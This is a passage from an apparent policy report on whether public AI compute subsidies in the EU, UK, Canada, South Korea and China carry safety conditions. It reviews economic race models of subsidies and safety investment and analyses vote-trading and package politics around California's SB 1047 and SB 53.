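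The broadest condition restricts who can use the site. Operators must screen requests for access, and a public governance body must approve in advance any agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten the EU's security or interests. Governments would pay for roughly a third of the equipment, but the screening covers the whole site, including capacity that a large American cloud company rents and resells under its own arrangements.

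This is a true conditional benefit, and it could keep some dangerous users away from powerful chips. But the screening covers only who the users are and where they come from, so a respectable European company could pass it and then train a model that gives useful help with biological weapons.

The tender also requires operators to comply with the AI Act, which adds little because the Act already binds them where it applies. Most of its duties fall on those who develop or use AI, and a company that only rents out chips may do neither. The clause might at least let public buyers treat a breach of the law as a breach of contract.

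The AI Act would still reach the largest projects at a gigafactory, simply because of their size. Suppose a developer used all 25,000 chips at a medium site in its first phase, and each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum. The time needed to reach the threshold for the stricter duties would be:

10^25 ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

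A developer using a tenth of the site would need about four months. Either developer would then have to assess and reduce serious risks, as it would if it had rented the same chips privately.

The 2024 test for "trustworthy and ethical" proposals probably does not apply to the gigafactories, because it covers supercomputers that EuroHPC JU owns or co-owns, and under the July tender the operators would own the machines. The 2026 regulation instead requires the governing board to set the conditions for the EU's share of computing time. It requires rules on users' location, free access and priority for EU-funded research, but contains no equivalent rule about the models.

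The board could still add a safety requirement. Operators will already have to send the board a yearly audit of what users did with the EU's computing time, so the board could ask those users to report safety tests as well. It could also require a published safety plan from anyone who wanted an allocation large enough to cross the AI Act's threshold. The plan would repeat a legal duty for most companies, but it would be new for university groups that the Act exempts, and some of the EU's time may go to projects building openly available frontier models.

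### Britain pays for safety research directly

Britain's main offer is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The UK government announced grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Applicants have to work on one of two problems set out in the institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it tries to, or how to design systems that don't try to take such actions.

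Recipients have to do a great deal about safety in return, because the fund is earmarked for safety work and its eligibility rules restrict the money to that subject. The fund gives mathematicians and computer scientists a reason to take up problems they might otherwise have ignored, but it places no new duty on AI companies.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 for full proposals and announced the first 60 grantees. The fund has reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about a fifth. At $1.30 to the pound, the whole fund equals about eight hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

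Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the AI Security Institute's partners in the project, so some of the money for independent safety research comes from the companies whose models create the need for it. This partly reverses the usual direction of a subsidy, because companies are contributing to a public programme. Their contributions do not oblige them to change how they train or release models. Government and charitable funders make the project less dependent on any one company, but OpenAI's share is large enough that losing it would harm the project.

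The cloud credits are the clearest case of computing power reserved for safety work. At late November 2026 prices, £5 million would rent about 78 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year. That is enough for many experiments on small and medium-sized models but far too little to reproduce the training of a frontier model.

The government also has its own supercomputers for AI, collectively called the AI Research Resource. When it founded the institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to them, so that government testers would not have to ask developers for computing power. Priority access is weaker than a fixed share, though, because the amount of computing power depends on how much the institute requests and what else is running. The arrangement also puts no safety duty on the universities and companies that use the rest of the machines.

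### Canada's two separate budgets

In its 2024 budget, Canada's federal government promised C$2 billion for AI computing, 40 times the C$50 million it promised for a safety institute. It later allocated up to C$1 billion of the computing money to public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encouraging private data centres and up to C$300 million to helping smaller companies buy computing time.

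The safety institute pays for research and works with its counterparts abroad, for example by helping to fund Britain's Alignment Project. It does not decide who gets the subsidies for computing, so a start-up can apply for one without the institute examining its model.

Canada also had no general AI law when this spending began. The government had proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Companies that ask for a government's help give it a good reason to question them, so Canada could have used the computing money to ask for some of what the bill would have required. Brad Carson proposed a similar use of American federal contracts.

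The forty-to-one ratio may be reasonable, since chips cost far more than researchers do. The more serious weakness is that the institute has no influence over the projects the larger budget funds. Even a modest rule, such as requiring a safety assessment for the few largest allocations, would have let the institute apply its expertise to projects the government was already paying for.

### South Korea's combined statute

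South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest foreign equivalent of California's SB 53. It directs the government to support AI research, training data, small companies and data centres. It also places duties on AI businesses and gives a national AI safety institute a legal basis.

The safety duties are strictest for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold the government set by decree and the same as California's. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for responding to accidents. Companies offering "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring must manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. Other companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

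South Korea's AI Basic Act includes both support for the AI industry and duties for developers, but most of the support doesn't legally depend on meeting those duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. Most developers would worry far more about losing a large public allocation of chips.

Government purchasing is the exception. The Act directs public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give preference to products that have passed a safety certification or an assessment of their effects on people's rights. Neither is strictly compulsory for the seller, but the preference gives companies that want public customers a reason to complete one. The state may also help smaller companies with the cost of certification.

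This preference for certified products is a better-designed incentive than anything in SB 53, but it is mild, because a public buyer can still choose an uncertified product that is cheaper or works better. It also applies only to particular uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and will do little to influence how a frontier developer trains the underlying model.

### China's local subsidies and national registration

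Chinese cities subsidise AI computing, while the central government decides which AI services the public may use. Beijing's city government pays 100 million yuan a year towards the computing costs of companies that provide large AI models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programmes. Beijing's subsidy is worth $14 million, at about seven yuan to the dollar. That would matter to a young company but would pay for only about three hours of Anthropic's computing.

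The subsidies are part of a much larger public effort. Nagar and Eaves describe more than 30 city computing centres and a national network meant to make computing power available like water or electricity. Researchers can pay to use it, and official plans name universities and companies as intended users. American export controls on advanced chips are part of the motive, since a country that cannot buy enough chips has more reason to share the ones it has.

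Separate national rules, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials look closely at whether the service might produce politically forbidden content. A model could avoid such content and still give dangerous help with a cyberattack, so registration is only partly a safety measure in the sense used by Californian or European legislators.

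It is unclear whether Beijing subsidizes only companies that have registered. If it does, the condition probably changes little for a company with a public chatbot, which has to register anyway. A company that failed to register would lose its subsidy as well as facing the regulator. Only companies outside the registration rules, such as one whose model is used solely inside factories, would have to do anything extra to get the subsidy.

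### Which programmes attach a safety condition?

The table applies the same question to each programme. Benefits count as conditional even if the requirement is vague or mainly about national security.

| Programme | What the recipient must do that it otherwise would not | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Propose "trustworthy and ethical" AI | Conditional, but vague |
| EU gigafactories | Screen users and keep operations under European control | Conditional, mainly for security |
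| UK Alignment Project | Carry out safety research | Earmark |
| UK public supercomputers | Nothing that follows from the safety institute's priority access | Money beside safety work |
| Canadian computing programme | Nothing that involves the safety institute | Money beside safety work |
| South Korean research and data-centre support | Nothing beyond the duties in the same Act | Bundled bill |
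| South Korean public purchasing | Get certified or assessed to receive preference | Conditional, but mild |
| Beijing computing subsidy | Possibly register, which public services must do anyway | Unclear; probably money beside rules |

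## When does a subsidy lead developers to spend more on safety?

A developer that gets cheap computing time with no safety conditions can use it to test its AI models more carefully, to make them more capable, or both. Mathematical models of that choice suggest that cheaper compute alone can reduce safety as easily as improve it. Payments for safety work look more promising, but some of them can also reduce safety when developers are racing each other.

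### A race between developers who buy compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between two uses. X_p is the compute it puts into performance, and X_s is the compute it puts into safety. Its performance, p, is:

p = B·X_p^β

B is the developer's productivity at performance research, and β sets how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. Experiments on neural networks support a curve of this shape for performance. There is much less evidence for safety, but the model gives it a similar curve:

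s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

The variable s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). Odds of 10 mean ten chances of a safe outcome for every chance of a disaster, or a 0.909 probability of safety. A and α play the same roles for safety as B and β do for performance.

The most important symbol is θ (theta), which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. It represents the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is zero, better performance makes no difference to safety. θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are capable and safe.

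A developer's chance of winning the race is p_i/Σp_j, its own performance divided by the total for all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, each developer i suffers a loss of d_i. With σ as the probability that no disaster happens, developer i's expected payoff is:

u_i = σ·(p_i/Σp_j) − (1 − σ)·d_i − r·(X_s,i + X_p,i)

The three terms are the developer's expected winnings, its expected loss from a disaster and its compute costs. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, so σ is the product of their individual probabilities of avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

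A developer that moves chips from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning but increases a risk that everyone shares. It considers only its own loss from that risk, so developers may choose less safety than they would all prefer.

### Why cheaper compute can make models less safe

Suppose a subsidy lets a developer multiply both kinds of compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies those odds by c^(−θβ). Together these give:

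new odds = old odds × c^(α − θβ)

The odds therefore improve if α is greater than θβ and get worse if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical developers each chose their best response to the others. Making compute more expensive improved safety only if θ was greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but its equations and results support this version.)

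For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Two developers each start with odds of 10, and a subsidy lets each quadruple its compute for both safety and performance.

| | Before the subsidy | After, if θ = 0.5 | After, if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to the odds | – | 4^0.25 = 1.41 | 4^(−0.25) = 0.71 |
| Odds of a safe outcome, each developer | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
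| Probability that one developer avoids disaster | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Probability that both avoid disaster | 0.826 | 0.872 | 0.768 |

Each developer does four times as much safety work in both cases, but a disaster becomes more likely when θ is 1.5. The example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, so it is not an equilibrium. Real developers would change the split in response to the new price and to each other.

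The effect of a general compute subsidy therefore depends on a number that is hard to measure. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improved at a similar rate as they got larger. This is encouraging for ordinary chatbots but weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because checking whether a model refuses a rude request is much easier than checking whether its developer could keep control of it.

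### What happens when only one developer gets help

A government could instead offer cheap compute to a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy of this kind makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals cannot realistically compete, which lets it stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety.

A moderate subsidy can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, the first cuts in one developer's price make a disaster more likely, because its performance grows faster than its safety work can compensate for. Safety improves again only when the discount is large enough to effectively end the competition.

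Targeted help could be extremely expensive. In most of the paper's examples, it halves one developer's price. Halving Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs would take about $20 billion a year at its recent rate of spending, even if the company bought nothing extra. Its largest rivals might well keep racing anyway. The paper's result also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. If a better model is worth more in itself, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance after the others have given up.

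The effect on safety also depends on which developer gets the subsidy. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. When θ is high, giving a half-price deal to the stronger developer is safer, because a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. Helping the weaker one narrows the gap, which gives both more reason to skimp on safety. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, subsidising neither was safest.

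When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker developer. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap between them would push the weaker one to neglect safety to keep up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this mechanism, since players who fell behind in the experiment chose unsafe development more often.

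Whether it helps to subsidise the most cautious developer depends on why that developer is cautious. One developer might believe that safety takes a lot of work while its rival thinks it is easy. If they disagree strongly enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the developer that expects safety to be hard. This is not guaranteed in the model if every developer can cause a disaster.

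A developer might instead be cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case it is often safer to subsidise its less cautious rival. Subsidising the cautious developer puts pressure on the rival, which responds by cutting safety, perhaps by more than the cautious developer can make up for. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it is under a little less pressure to cut safety, and the cautious developer still will not sacrifice much safety to catch up. But in one example with high θ, making safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive reversed this result.

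These findings are best read as warnings rather than predictions. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and checked whether each claim held. The model also fixes the number of developers, so it cannot show what happens if cheap compute brings new companies into the race, which is one aim of programmes for start-ups. The subsidised developer in the model makes no commitments in return for the subsidy.

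### A subsidy can help consumers without improving safety

Qian and colleagues, who study Chinese cities' computing subsidies, asked whether these subsidies benefit the people who buy AI products. In their model, one company owns a general-purpose model, and two competing firms pay to fine-tune it on their own data, as legal software companies do. The government covers part of the owner's computing costs for fine-tuning. The owner then charges less, the two firms train on more data, and their products improve.

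Consumers gain at every level of subsidy, but the gain justifies the public cost only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. If preparing data is expensive, for instance, firms cannot do much more fine-tuning even when computing costs them less. The government's share of the bill must also stay below a ceiling. Above it, firms fine-tune so much that the subsidy costs more than consumers gain.

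The model has no separate measure of safety, so a product that gives better legal advice counts as an improvement even if it is also easier to misuse. As chips get cheaper, a subsidy becomes more likely in this model to benefit consumers by more than it costs. But if θ is above the threshold in the race model, the same fall in prices already makes developers less safe, and a subsidy would make that worse.

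### Rewards and penalties

A government can also base its help on how a developer behaves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in PLOS ONE in 2021) compares rewards for safe developers with penalties for unsafe ones. In its model, pairs of developers race through a series of rounds. Taking precautions takes money and time, so an unsafe developer moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

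Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only when there is no disaster. As a group they do better than safe developers when:

1.5 × (1 − risk of disaster) > 1

This holds if the risk is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without any intervention because the risk is so great. Between those two levels, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because an unsafe developer finishes before a safe one and takes the whole prize.

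The rewards and penalties come from other developers and change how fast the targeted developer progresses. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Jensen and colleagues describe these incentives as government taxes and subsidies. The analogy is reasonable, but a government would fund a subsidy with public money, whereas here the developer giving the reward is slowed by it.

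Penalties usually worked better in the middle range. They could improve safety even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target, whereas a reward had to give the recipient more speed than it cost the giver. With a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers that reward each other can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds:

1 − (1 + 3 − 1.5)/(3 × 1.5) = 44 per cent

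Without rewards, the figure is 78 per cent. But developers who give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer does even better by accepting rewards and never giving any. A government that paid for the rewards would avoid this problem.

The paper's main argument for rewards is that strong penalties can also stop developers from taking risks that are worth taking. It therefore recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. This argument is weak for catastrophic risks. The model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so a one-in-three chance of disaster can be acceptable in it. If the model also counted harm to the public, far fewer risks would be worth taking and the case for penalties would be stronger.

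It is also easier for a reward to improve safety in this model than in the race for performance, because a safe developer stays equally safe however fast it moves. In the race for performance, a reward in the form of compute could undermine a developer's precautions when θ is high, unless the developer also had to increase its safety work.

### Paying for the safety work itself

Jensen and colleagues propose future research on contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Their equations already suggest what such a contract would have to require.

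If the earlier developer with a θ of 1.5 quadruples its compute for performance, its performance doubles, which divides its odds of a safe outcome by 2^1.5, or 2.83. To offset this, it needs eight times as much safety compute, because the square root of 8 is also 2.83. If it first used 10 units of compute for safety and 90 for performance, it would now need 80 for safety and 360 for performance. Safety's share of compute would have to rise from 10 to 18 per cent to keep the risk the same. A contract that only required the developer to keep that share at 10 per cent would leave it less safe than before the subsidy.

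*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a subsidy that covers only safety work. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The firms lose money when the chatbot does something harmful, such as giving bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can prevent some of these accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The subsidy lowers the price of that work, so the provider and the firms do more of it and earn higher profits, at the public's expense.

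Some of the public money replaces what the companies would have spent anyway. Suppose the firms do nearly all the safety work, and accidents become half as frequent when they use four times as much safety data. If the government pays half the cost, Tsoy's formula implies that the firms increase their safety work by a factor of:

2^(2/3) = 1.59

For every $100 firms used to spend on safety, total spending rises to $159, and the government and the firms each pay half, or about $79. The government's money therefore adds $59 of safety work and saves the firms the other $20.

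The best recipient of a subsidy depends on who is investing in safety. If the firms that use a model are already investing, subsidising them increases total safety investment. If they leave safety entirely to the model's provider, the subsidy should go to the provider. The provider has a reason to invest too little, because a safer model benefits every firm that uses it and the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover some of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved.

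A government could also set a minimum level of safety, which would cost it much less. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never reduces total safety work, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its product, found instead that a weak minimum could reduce investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition between firms.

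None of this transfers easily to frontier developers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes an AI system less useful, which removes most of the conflict between safety and performance that drives the race model. The results are more relevant to a government that wants fewer harmful chatbot answers than to one that fears AI will help with biological weapons.

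### Paying developers to report dangers

A subsidy can reward one specific safety action, which can be easier to check than a promise about overall safety, but other developers will react to it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a payment that a laboratory receives only if it publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence lets others prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But more advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research.

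Anthropic's announcement of Mythos reached both kinds of audience. Software companies learned that they had vulnerabilities to fix, and competitors learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find them. Unlike the competitors in Ding's model, they did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning alone, because Anthropic also published test scores.

The table gives the results of Ding's numerical example. The reward is in the model's units, in which verifying and publishing a warning costs the laboratory from 0 to 12.

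| Reward for a warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward nearly doubles the safety benefit, because laboratories issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld. Larger rewards produce more warnings but make each one more likely to speed up the rival. Once the reward passes 4.2, public warnings do more harm than good. The changes are small partly because laboratories find a danger in only a fifth of the example's projects, and in most of those cases they don't disclose it. The numbers are invented, so the useful result is that there is a limit to how large the reward should be.

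Unpaid warnings don't have this problem in the model. The laboratory suffers from an accident too, so it warns voluntarily only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A payment removes that safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to warn. This reasoning is less convincing if an accident would mainly hurt people outside the industry, since the laboratory would then ignore much of the harm.

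Confidential reports work much better. Ding added a private channel to the example in which the reward was 3.25, and assumed that it reached fewer of the people who could respond. Some advanced laboratories used it, and the chance that a public warning would speed up the rival fell from 61 to 8 per cent. The reduction in accident risk grew more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points. A government that pays for warnings should therefore probably accept them in private as well.

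### Paying the people who check

Public money could instead go to outside assessors. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators much like the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies can see its choice before deciding how carefully to behave.

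Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave well when they face a good regulator, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. In the main example, good methods cost the regulator 1 unit and detect 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a poor regulator spends nothing and detects none. If companies behave well only when they face a good regulator, a good regulator loses 1 unit and a poor one breaks even. Regulators therefore learn not to invest in good methods, and companies go back to being unsafe.

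Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back if it misses a violation. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator that detects violations well keeps 0.2 after its costs, while one that detects them poorly loses its payment. Good detection is now profitable even when it deters companies from committing violations and so finds none.

This scheme has trouble getting started if companies ignore the regulators at first. When every company is unsafe, even a good regulator misses many violations and often loses its payment. On average it then earns:

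1.2 × 0.6² − 1 = −0.57

The government would do better to save its money. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units to make good detection worthwhile from the start, but payments that large can also lead regulators to slow down low-risk development.

The government must also find the violations that regulators missed, so it needs capable testers of its own. Without such testers, it could not tell a good regulator that had no violations to report from a poor one that had missed them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds the public, as users of AI, to a similar model. Some trustworthy development emerged when governments could recognise and reward good regulators, provided that the AI was not too risky for its users. It could also emerge when users trusted AI only if its regulators were effective, as long as regulation did not cost too much.

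### More safety work does not end the race

A condition that makes developers do more safety research still leaves them free to develop dangerous models quickly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how long three laboratories would take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months when they race. They take 69 months if all three must follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, which leaves far more time for safety research.

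In this model, laboratories initially put 5 per cent of their compute into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Making every laboratory raise that share to 25 per cent would reduce the chance to 53.6 per cent, while the common limit on capability research would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. A subsidy that paid for five times as much safety research would therefore help considerably in the model but leave most of the danger in place.

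Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit to the contest for commercial leadership. The rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The safety audits in the White House accord would not slow the race in this model, because each laboratory would gain as much as before from going faster. A voluntary slowdown by a single laboratory achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only part of the way.

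These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a measurement. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the contest's share of the difference falls to 44 per cent.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, examines whether a laboratory should find the compute for more safety research by serving its customers less or by doing less capability research. Taking it from customers, who lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the race, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the less dangerous scenario. A government could in principle provide that compute instead, so customers would not have to give anything up. Early safety research makes every later model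 less dangerous, and Gan finds that safety research should get more compute relative to customers near the start than later. This suggests that a subsidy would do most good if it arrived early.

In theory, a subsidy condition requiring openness could slow the race more than one requiring safety spending. If every laboratory had to publish its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all three would slow to the pace of the common limit. EuroHPC's publication condition is a small step in that direction, but it does not apply to frontier developers that buy their own chips. In practice, publication is also delayed, laboratories keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

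## Do packages that pay some groups win more support for rules?

Adding a benefit to a safety bill can win over legislators who care little about AI risk. It can also lose votes, because some people will reject a whole bill over one part of it. Experiments on climate policy have found both effects, depending on what researchers added. There is little evidence that public compute decided the outcome of the AI bills of 2024 to 2026. There is stronger evidence that relief from state laws drove supporters away.

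### How two losing measures can pass together

Suppose three legislators, Ames, Brook and Cole, are considering two measures that each need two votes. Ames wants safety duties for AI developers. Brook wants a public computing cluster for the university in her district. Cole wants neither. The table shows how much each legislator gains or loses, and each votes for a proposal only if their own total from it is above zero.

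| Proposal | Ames | Brook | Cole | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties alone | +5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Cluster alone | −2 | +5 | −2 | 1 |
| Duties and cluster | +3 | +3 | −4 | 2 |
| Duties, cluster and preemption | −1 | +4 | −1 | 1 |

Each measure fails by two votes to one on its own, but both pass when combined in one bill. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling. Ames and Brook could also trade by promising to support each other's separate bills, but a single bill is safer because neither can collect the benefit and then back out.

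The last row adds preemption of state laws, which is worth 3 to Cole, 1 to Brook and -4 to Ames. The package is now less bad for Cole, but he still votes against it, and so does Ames. If preemption were worth 5 to Cole instead, he and Brook would pass the package over the opposition of Ames, who had wanted the safety duties.

Even the two-part package is fragile. Brook would rather have the cluster alone, and Cole would rather lose 2 than 4, so both would gain from an amendment deleting the safety duties. Ames and Cole would then vote down the cluster, leaving nothing. But Ames and Brook both prefer the original package to nothing, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is the voting paradox, and *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) presents a proof that it is logically equivalent to vote trading. In practice, Ames needs Brook to keep voting against amendments that Brook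 privately favors.

Cole loses from a deal he had no part in. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed formally that trading helps the traders but can harm everyone else. In the table, the gains from the two-part package still exceed the losses by 2. If each measure were worth only 3 to its supporter, the package would still pass, but the three legislators together would lose 2. If Cole also had a project like these and every pair made a deal, all three measures would pass, and each legislator would gain 3 and lose 4. Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was probably good for society, but they worried more about systematic trading.

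It is hard to tell how often this happens in real legislatures. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) explains that legislators prefer to keep their deals secret and that most earlier evidence came from a few votes or a few members. Researchers can more easily test packages by showing members of the public different versions of a policy, but this leaves out the bargaining. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out in the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* that a voter in a referendum on one issue cannot easily trade that vote for a favour on another. An experiment can still show whether an added benefit makes a bill more popular, which legislators also care about.

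### What climate experiments found

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested 40 climate, social and economic policies in two conjoint experiments on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, people judge packages whose parts vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each part changes support. Climate packages were more popular when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee, particularly among people of colour.

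According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs to a climate package raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, compared with packages that had no economic policy. An increase of that size would give a proposal with 45 per cent support a majority of 51 to 59 per cent.

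Two members of the team, Stokes and Mildenberger (2020), made a political case for linking the policies in an essay on climate and the economy. They argued that fossil-fuel companies will describe any climate reform as harmful to people on low and middle incomes. A package can weaken this attack by offsetting those people's costs. This reasoning applies less well to frontier AI. In California's SB 53, the safety duties and the public computing cluster affect different people, so the cluster does not compensate anyone for a cost the duties impose.

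A later experiment, described in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, was much less encouraging. Renae Marshall and colleagues asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies. Some people saw the policies alone, while others saw them paired with infrastructure spending, economic redistribution, a social justice measure such as race and gender quotas for contracts, or a pause on new environmental regulations.

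| Added policy | Effect on support for the climate policy |
|---|---|
| Pause on new environmental regulations | Fell among liberals and moderates, unchanged among conservatives |
| Social justice measure | Fell among conservatives and moderates, unchanged among liberals |
| Infrastructure spending | No clear change |
| Economic redistribution | No clear change |

The researchers attribute the losses to negativity bias, the tendency to oppose policies one dislikes more strongly than one supports policies one likes. In the experiment, combining climate policy with less regulation did not win over conservatives, and it turned liberals and moderates against the package. A sponsor who offers each side something it wants may therefore lose some support from both.

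The two studies' results are closer than they seem. Marshall and colleagues saw a pattern similar to the 2020 results when they added economic redistribution, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. If they divided their participants evenly among the five versions, each group had about 500 people. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of less than about six points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Six points is the bottom of the range in the earlier study, so the later experiment could have missed a real but modest benefit.

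Stokes and Mildenberger wrote that their research showed packages expanding public support "even among Republicans". But according to UC Santa Barbara's account of the 2020 study, support rose among Democrats and stayed the same among Republicans. If that account is right, a package can become more popular overall while dividing the parties further, which would do little to help a bill that needs votes from both.

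A direct test for AI would show some people safety duties alone, others duties with a public cluster, and others duties with preemption. In the climate results, infrastructure spending made no clear difference to support, while the pause on regulations lost support on one side and gained none on the other. A public cluster resembles the infrastructure spending and preemption resembles the pause, so they might have similar effects. These are only analogies, though, and most voters know far less about computing clusters than about roads, so their views may depend heavily on who explains the policy to them.

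### What the cluster added to California's bills

California's two frontier safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, provide a rough check on the first of these guesses. Both included CalCompute and passed the Legislature, but Governor Newsom signed only SB 53. The SB 1047 votes below come from California Compute, the group planning the cluster, and the Assembly's vote on SB 53 comes from a California Legislature analysis.

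| Vote | Main contents | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 2024 | Strict duties, cluster | 32 | 1 |
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | Amended duties, cluster | 48 | 16 |
| SB 1047, Senate, August 2024 | Amended duties, cluster | 30 | 9 |
| SB 53, Senate, first version, 2025 | Whistleblower protection, cluster | 37 | 0 |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | Lighter duties, whistleblower protection, cluster | 45 | 7 |

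Both bills included the cluster, so it cannot explain why Newsom signed only one of them, but it might have helped both pass the Legislature. Testing this would require a vote on an otherwise identical bill without the cluster, and California never held one. New York passed a similar frontier law without a public cluster, so a cluster is not always necessary.

The votes show that the cluster was easy to support. In April 2025, before Wiener added the developers' duties to SB 53, Economic Security California Action (2025) expected a committee to approve the bill by consent, a procedure for uncontroversial measures. After he added them, every Democrat on the Assembly Appropriations Committee supported the bill and the Republicans did not vote, the group reported. The cluster was no less popular than before, but including it did not win Republican votes for the duties.

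It also did not stop opposition to SB 1047 from growing. The number of senators voting against the bill rose from one in May 2024 to nine in August, even though legislators had significantly amended it in between. By August the bill had attracted national attention, and a senator who had barely noticed it in the spring would have heard from both sides.

The lighter bill also won fewer votes in the Assembly than the stricter one, 45 compared with 48, but the number of votes against fell from 16 to 7. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so members can make it harder to pass by not voting, without publicly opposing it. The changes between the two bills seem to have softened opposition more than they won new supporters.

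### Whom did CalCompute bring in?

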